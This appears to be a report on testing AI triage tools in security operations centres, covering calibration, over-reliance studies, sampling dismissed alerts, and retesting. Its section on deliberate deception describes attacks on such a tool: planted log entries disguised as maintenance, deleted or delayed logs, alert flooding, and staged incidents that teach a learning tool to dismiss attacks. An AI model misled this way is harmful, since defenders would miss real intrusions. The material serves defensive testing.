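The base-rate uncertainty here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three tools. The overconfident tool adds 0.09 to this for calibration error, and the tool in the last row subtracts 0.09 for separating the findings.

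A tool can also separate cases well even when its confidence percentages are wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an organisation could let such a tool handle the half of its cases with the highest confidence and send the rest to people. But the organisation could not rely on the percentages to decide when the tool may act without approval. The 92% that Uetz and colleagues reported for their alert-ranking method measures how well it separates cases.

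Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if the SOC has records of past reviews. If reviewers confirmed only 60% of the findings that the tool scored at 90%, the SOC can replace that score with 60%. It is harder to correct scores that don't separate real findings from false ones, because the tool needs better evidence or a better model.

Language models have often been overconfident about security. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026), three models wrote code for 100 security-sensitive tasks and estimated how likely each program was to be secure. Their estimates were too high by roughly 24 to 46 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In a harder task, the models tried to fix known vulnerabilities in real projects. Between 70% and 83% of their patches failed the tests even though the model had rated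 them at least 80% likely to be secure.

Some of the overconfidence in the easier test comes from the scoring. The researchers told the models to assume the code worked, then counted broken code as insecure. Calibration improved when they removed the broken programs first. The results may not hold for the strongest current models, because the researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls the wider evidence on language models' calibration mixed.

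### Is the analyst's reliance accurate?

An analyst can still use a tool sensibly if they know that its findings are right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Accurate confidence scores help only if the analyst takes them into account.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests planting errors and comparing how often people rely on a tool with how often it is correct. It also recommends recording whether people verify the tool's answers, because someone who relies on it heavily and rarely checks it may be over-relying even if her results look good.

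If 60 of a tool's 100 findings are real, rejecting some findings improves an analyst's accuracy only if she has evidence about which ones are false. If she accepted all 100, she would be right 60 times. If she accepted 60 at random, she would on average accept 36 real ones and reject 16 false ones, so she would be right 52 times. Calibrated reliance therefore doesn't mean accepting 60% of the findings because 60% are real.

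### When a good average hides a serious failure

Imagine a tool that gives every verdict 99% confidence. It judges 10,000 alerts, 100 of which concern the server that checks everyone's passwords:

| Alerts | Number | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900 | 9,801 | 99% | 0.01 |
| Password server | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.78 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,821 | 98.2% | 0.02 |

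Overall, the tool looks accurate and is overconfident by less than one point, but on the password server it is overconfident by 79 points. An attacker who controlled that server could log in as anyone, so the 80 errors there matter far more than the 99 routine ones.

A SOC would see the problem only if it looked at the results for that server separately. Published overall results can hide the same kind of problem. Tsegai and colleagues' agent missed seven attack alerts. Only five attack alerts in the test came from anything other than the two common kinds of web-server probing, so the agent could have missed all five without changing its overall miss rate.

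### Do confidence scores and explanations help?

Tool makers often try to calibrate analysts' trust by displaying a confidence score or an explanation. There is little evidence from security professionals about whether this works.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, compared three ways to display confidence, using a public collection of network traffic. No analysts took part. The researchers simulated them with fixed rules for when to escalate an alert. The results for one of their two detectors were:

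| Display | Simulated analyst escalates at | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50% or more | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Uncorrected confidence | 70% or more | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Corrected confidence, with a recommendation | 9% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 |

With the other detector, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77 under the recommended display. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that a well-designed display can prevent many misses, but they assumed a different threshold for each display, and lowering the threshold from 50% to 9% will reduce misses whatever the display shows. Their extra safety rule, which escalates alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, did not affect the results because the 9% threshold already escalates those alerts.

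The simulation shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The 9% threshold comes from treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm (1/11 ≈ 0.09). The researchers have designed a 40-person study to test whether analysts would follow the recommendation, but they report no results from it.

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judge 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would change the verdict. For example, an alert might have had lower priority if the address had not been on a list of known threats.

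| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence display with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The results suggest that a confidence score alone is a weak aid. About 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. Counterfactuals seem to improve accuracy but take more time and effort. Accuracy with counterfactuals did not differ significantly from accuracy with the combined display.

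However, the study's last measure, labelled "trust calibration", is a questionnaire about how much people trust the tool, so a higher score means more trust whether or not the tool deserves it. Rajhans doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so the study can't show whether any explanation style helped people notice mistakes. The study also had no group without explanations, and its results combine analysts and students. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security tools, and describes the recommendations as preliminary.

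The clearest evidence on how people respond to right and wrong advice comes from people outside security. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from a fictional AI model, half of which were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

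| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations raised participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. When a wrong answer had an explanation, participants also felt more confident and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (28%, compared with 65% without an explanation). Sources raised agreement with right answers but reduced it with wrong ones. When participants saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

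Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the tool is right. In the experiment, participants answered 48% of questions correctly with explanations and 53% with sources. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been correct about 72% of the time with explanations and 69% with sources. They would still have accepted more of the model's mistakes with explanations, and in a SOC those mistakes might include missing the attacks that matter most.

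Contradictions helped people notice some wrong answers. The explanation about Brazil, for instance, included population figures that showed the answer was wrong. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Contradictions offer limited protection, because better models will probably contradict themselves less often, and an analyst needs some expertise to notice a technical contradiction.

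Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one in every task that offered them. The benefit of sources may therefore have come mainly from a minority. The links in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but links to log entries written by an attacker could make a wrong verdict more convincing.

None of these studies shows that a particular display helps professional analysts tell a tool's right verdicts from its wrong ones. *ContextBuddy* (2025) also tested explanations of security alerts, but on non-experts, who needed statistics about past alerts before they could judge the explanations critically. Professionals may already have that background knowledge, but they have less time. Ndichu and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations help more as part of analysts' normal work than as separate displays.

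### Testing on the organisation's own cases

A supplier's test results may not hold in another organisation. In the earlier base-rate example, one alert in 1,000 was an attack, and only 8% of the detector's alarms were real. If one alert in 100 were an attack, 48% of its alarms would be real. An analyst should therefore trust the same alarm much more where attacks are more common.

A SOC can test a tool by having it record verdicts for a month while analysts work without seeing them. A senior analyst then investigates the cases where the tool and the analysts disagreed, along with a sample of those where they agreed, because both can make the same mistake. Without this review, the tool would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with an analyst. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, analysts judged 83% of alarms correctly, so a perfect tool scored against their verdicts would have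 appeared only 83% accurate.

The test should also cover poor operating conditions. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a framework that has not yet been tested experimentally, recommends replaying real logs with some data missing. This is particularly useful for agents, since those Tsegai and colleagues tested often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. A good tool would report that a data source was unavailable and pass the case to an analyst.

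The SOC needs separate results for each type of alert and each level of severity so that it can decide separately where to trust the tool. It might find that the tool is ready to close alerts from scheduled scans but not alerts about the password server.

### How many attacks did the tool dismiss?

Analysts soon discover a tool's false alarms because they have to investigate them, but they may never learn of the attacks it dismissed. To estimate how many it dismissed, someone has to investigate a random sample of the alerts it closed, preferably without seeing its reasons for closing them.

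Suppose a tool dismisses 10,000 alerts in a month and flags 100 real attacks. Analysts investigate 300 of the dismissed alerts and find three attacks, or 1%. That implies about 100 attacks among all the dismissed alerts:

estimated miss rate = 100 / (100 + 100) = 50%

A report that 99% of the dismissals were correct would be accurate, but the tool would be missing half of the attacks. The estimate of half is rough, because three attacks in a sample of 300 are consistent with about 20 to 290 attacks among the 10,000 (a 95% confidence interval), which gives a miss rate between 17% and 74%.

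If only 10 of the 10,000 dismissed alerts were attacks, a random sample of 300 would have about a 74% chance of including none of them. The SOC can improve its chances by checking more of the alerts where a miss would be most serious. If 200 of the dismissed alerts concern the password server, analysts might investigate all 200 and only 100 of the others. They should then calculate a separate miss rate for each group, because combining the two samples would make the overall rate look higher or lower than it is.

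Even a complete check of dismissed alerts can't reveal attacks that the alerts don't cover, such as four of the attacks at the supercomputing centre. A SOC can find some of these by tracing back every incident it learns about in another way, such as from a customer's call, and asking why the tool had no chance to catch it.

### What can a test prove about rare attacks?

Suppose a tool catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is p, and the attacks are independent of each other, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

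(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tool could therefore still miss about 1% of such attacks. For large tests, dividing three by the number of attacks gives nearly the same answer.

| Attacks tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply separately to each type of attack. To show a miss rate below 1% for each of ten types, a SOC would need about 3,000 attacks, and the tool would have to catch every one. The supercomputing centre had 11 successful attacks in five years. At that rate, collecting even the 300 needed for one type would take about 136 years.

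Most tests have to use simulated attacks or incidents from elsewhere. Cases that resemble each other provide less information than the same number of varied ones. Running one attack 300 times from different addresses mostly shows whether the tool can catch that attack.

How much a 1% miss rate matters depends on how many attacks the organisation faces. A company with two serious attacks a year would expect one miss in 50 years. A firm that defends thousands of clients and handles 5,000 attacks a year would expect 50 misses a year, and might need much stronger evidence before trusting the tool.

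Lee and See say that trust can rest on *performance* (what the machine has done), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (whether people are using it as its designers intended), so when results are scarce, an analyst can look at the other two. Trust that rests on only one of the three is more fragile. An analyst can examine a rule-based scanner's process by reading its rules. A language model's written explanation is weaker evidence because, as Kim and colleagues note, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The searches an agent ran are more useful, since an analyst can check whether it looked in the right places.

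### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the version the SOC tested. A new model, a different prompt or another data source can change a tool's behaviour, and a SOC that uses a cloud service may not control when the model changes. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* recommends keeping a collection of known incidents and harmless activity, and replaying it before every update.

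When an AI tool is updated, the SOC should compare the old and new versions on individual cases as well as on averages. If the old version gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 955, the update might have corrected 35 old errors and introduced 30 new ones, all 30 on attacks against the password server. Analysts who had learned where the old version failed would then be looking for the wrong mistakes.

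A collection of test cases becomes less useful if the SOC keeps adjusting the tool until it passes them. Holding some cases back for a final check would show whether the tool works only on the cases it was adjusted to pass, and adding recent incidents would keep the test relevant. Because a language model's answers can vary, the SOC should also run important cases several times.

A tool that hasn't changed may still need retesting, because attackers and organisations change. A sudden rise in alerts, or in how often analysts overrule the tool, is a reason to retest early. After a serious failure, *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* recommends limiting what the tool can do, telling analysts what went wrong and testing the repair before restoring the tool's permissions. Otherwise, analysts may lose trust in functions that the failure didn't affect.

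### Testing against deliberate deception

Ordinary tests don't include evidence designed to mislead the tool, so a SOC also needs people to attack the tool itself. They can run each attack twice, once normally and once with a planted log entry that makes the activity look like approved maintenance. If the tool catches 95 of 100 attacks in the normal runs but only 60 with the false entry, the 95% figure is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker who plants such entries.

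*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* lists other attacks to test. An attacker could delete or delay log data, or trigger so many alerts that analysts learn to ignore them. If the tool learns from closed cases, an attacker could also stage harmless incidents that teach it to dismiss similar ones later. Testers should examine the analysts' behavior as well as the tool's, since some of these attacks work by changing how much people trust the tool.

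The rare-event calculation doesn't apply to deliberate deception, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Even if 300 attempts to deceive the tool fail, an attacker may still find a method that works and use it repeatedly. The result shows only that the testers failed with the methods and time they had. Testing also can't rule out the hidden tampering that Taddeo and colleagues describe. A SOC can reduce the remaining risk by limiting what the tool can do when it is wrong.

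### Evidence that an analyst can check cheaply

A SOC cannot test every case in advance, so analysts also need a quick way to check individual verdicts. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* suggests that each alert should come with the reason for the verdict and one check that could prove the verdict wrong. It also suggests that the tool should list the data it used, the period the data cover and anything missing.

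Suppose a tool dismisses a large overnight transfer as a backup. An analyst would find it hard to check a fluent paragraph about normal backup behaviour, but could check the verdict in a minute if the tool linked to the backup schedule and gave the address the data went to. If the address isn't the backup server's, the verdict is probably wrong. The schedule should be kept where an intruder on the sending machine couldn't alter it.

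The check should test the tool's conclusion, not just confirm that the tool looked something up. A page the tool finds can be genuine but irrelevant to the case, as in the university's malware ticket.

Quick checks also make the other tests practical. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to investigate a dismissed alert, a sample of 300 takes 75 hours. If good evidence lets her settle two-thirds of them in one minute each, the same sample takes just over 28 hours. She should still investigate some of the quickly settled alerts in full, to make sure the quick check isn't missing attacks too.
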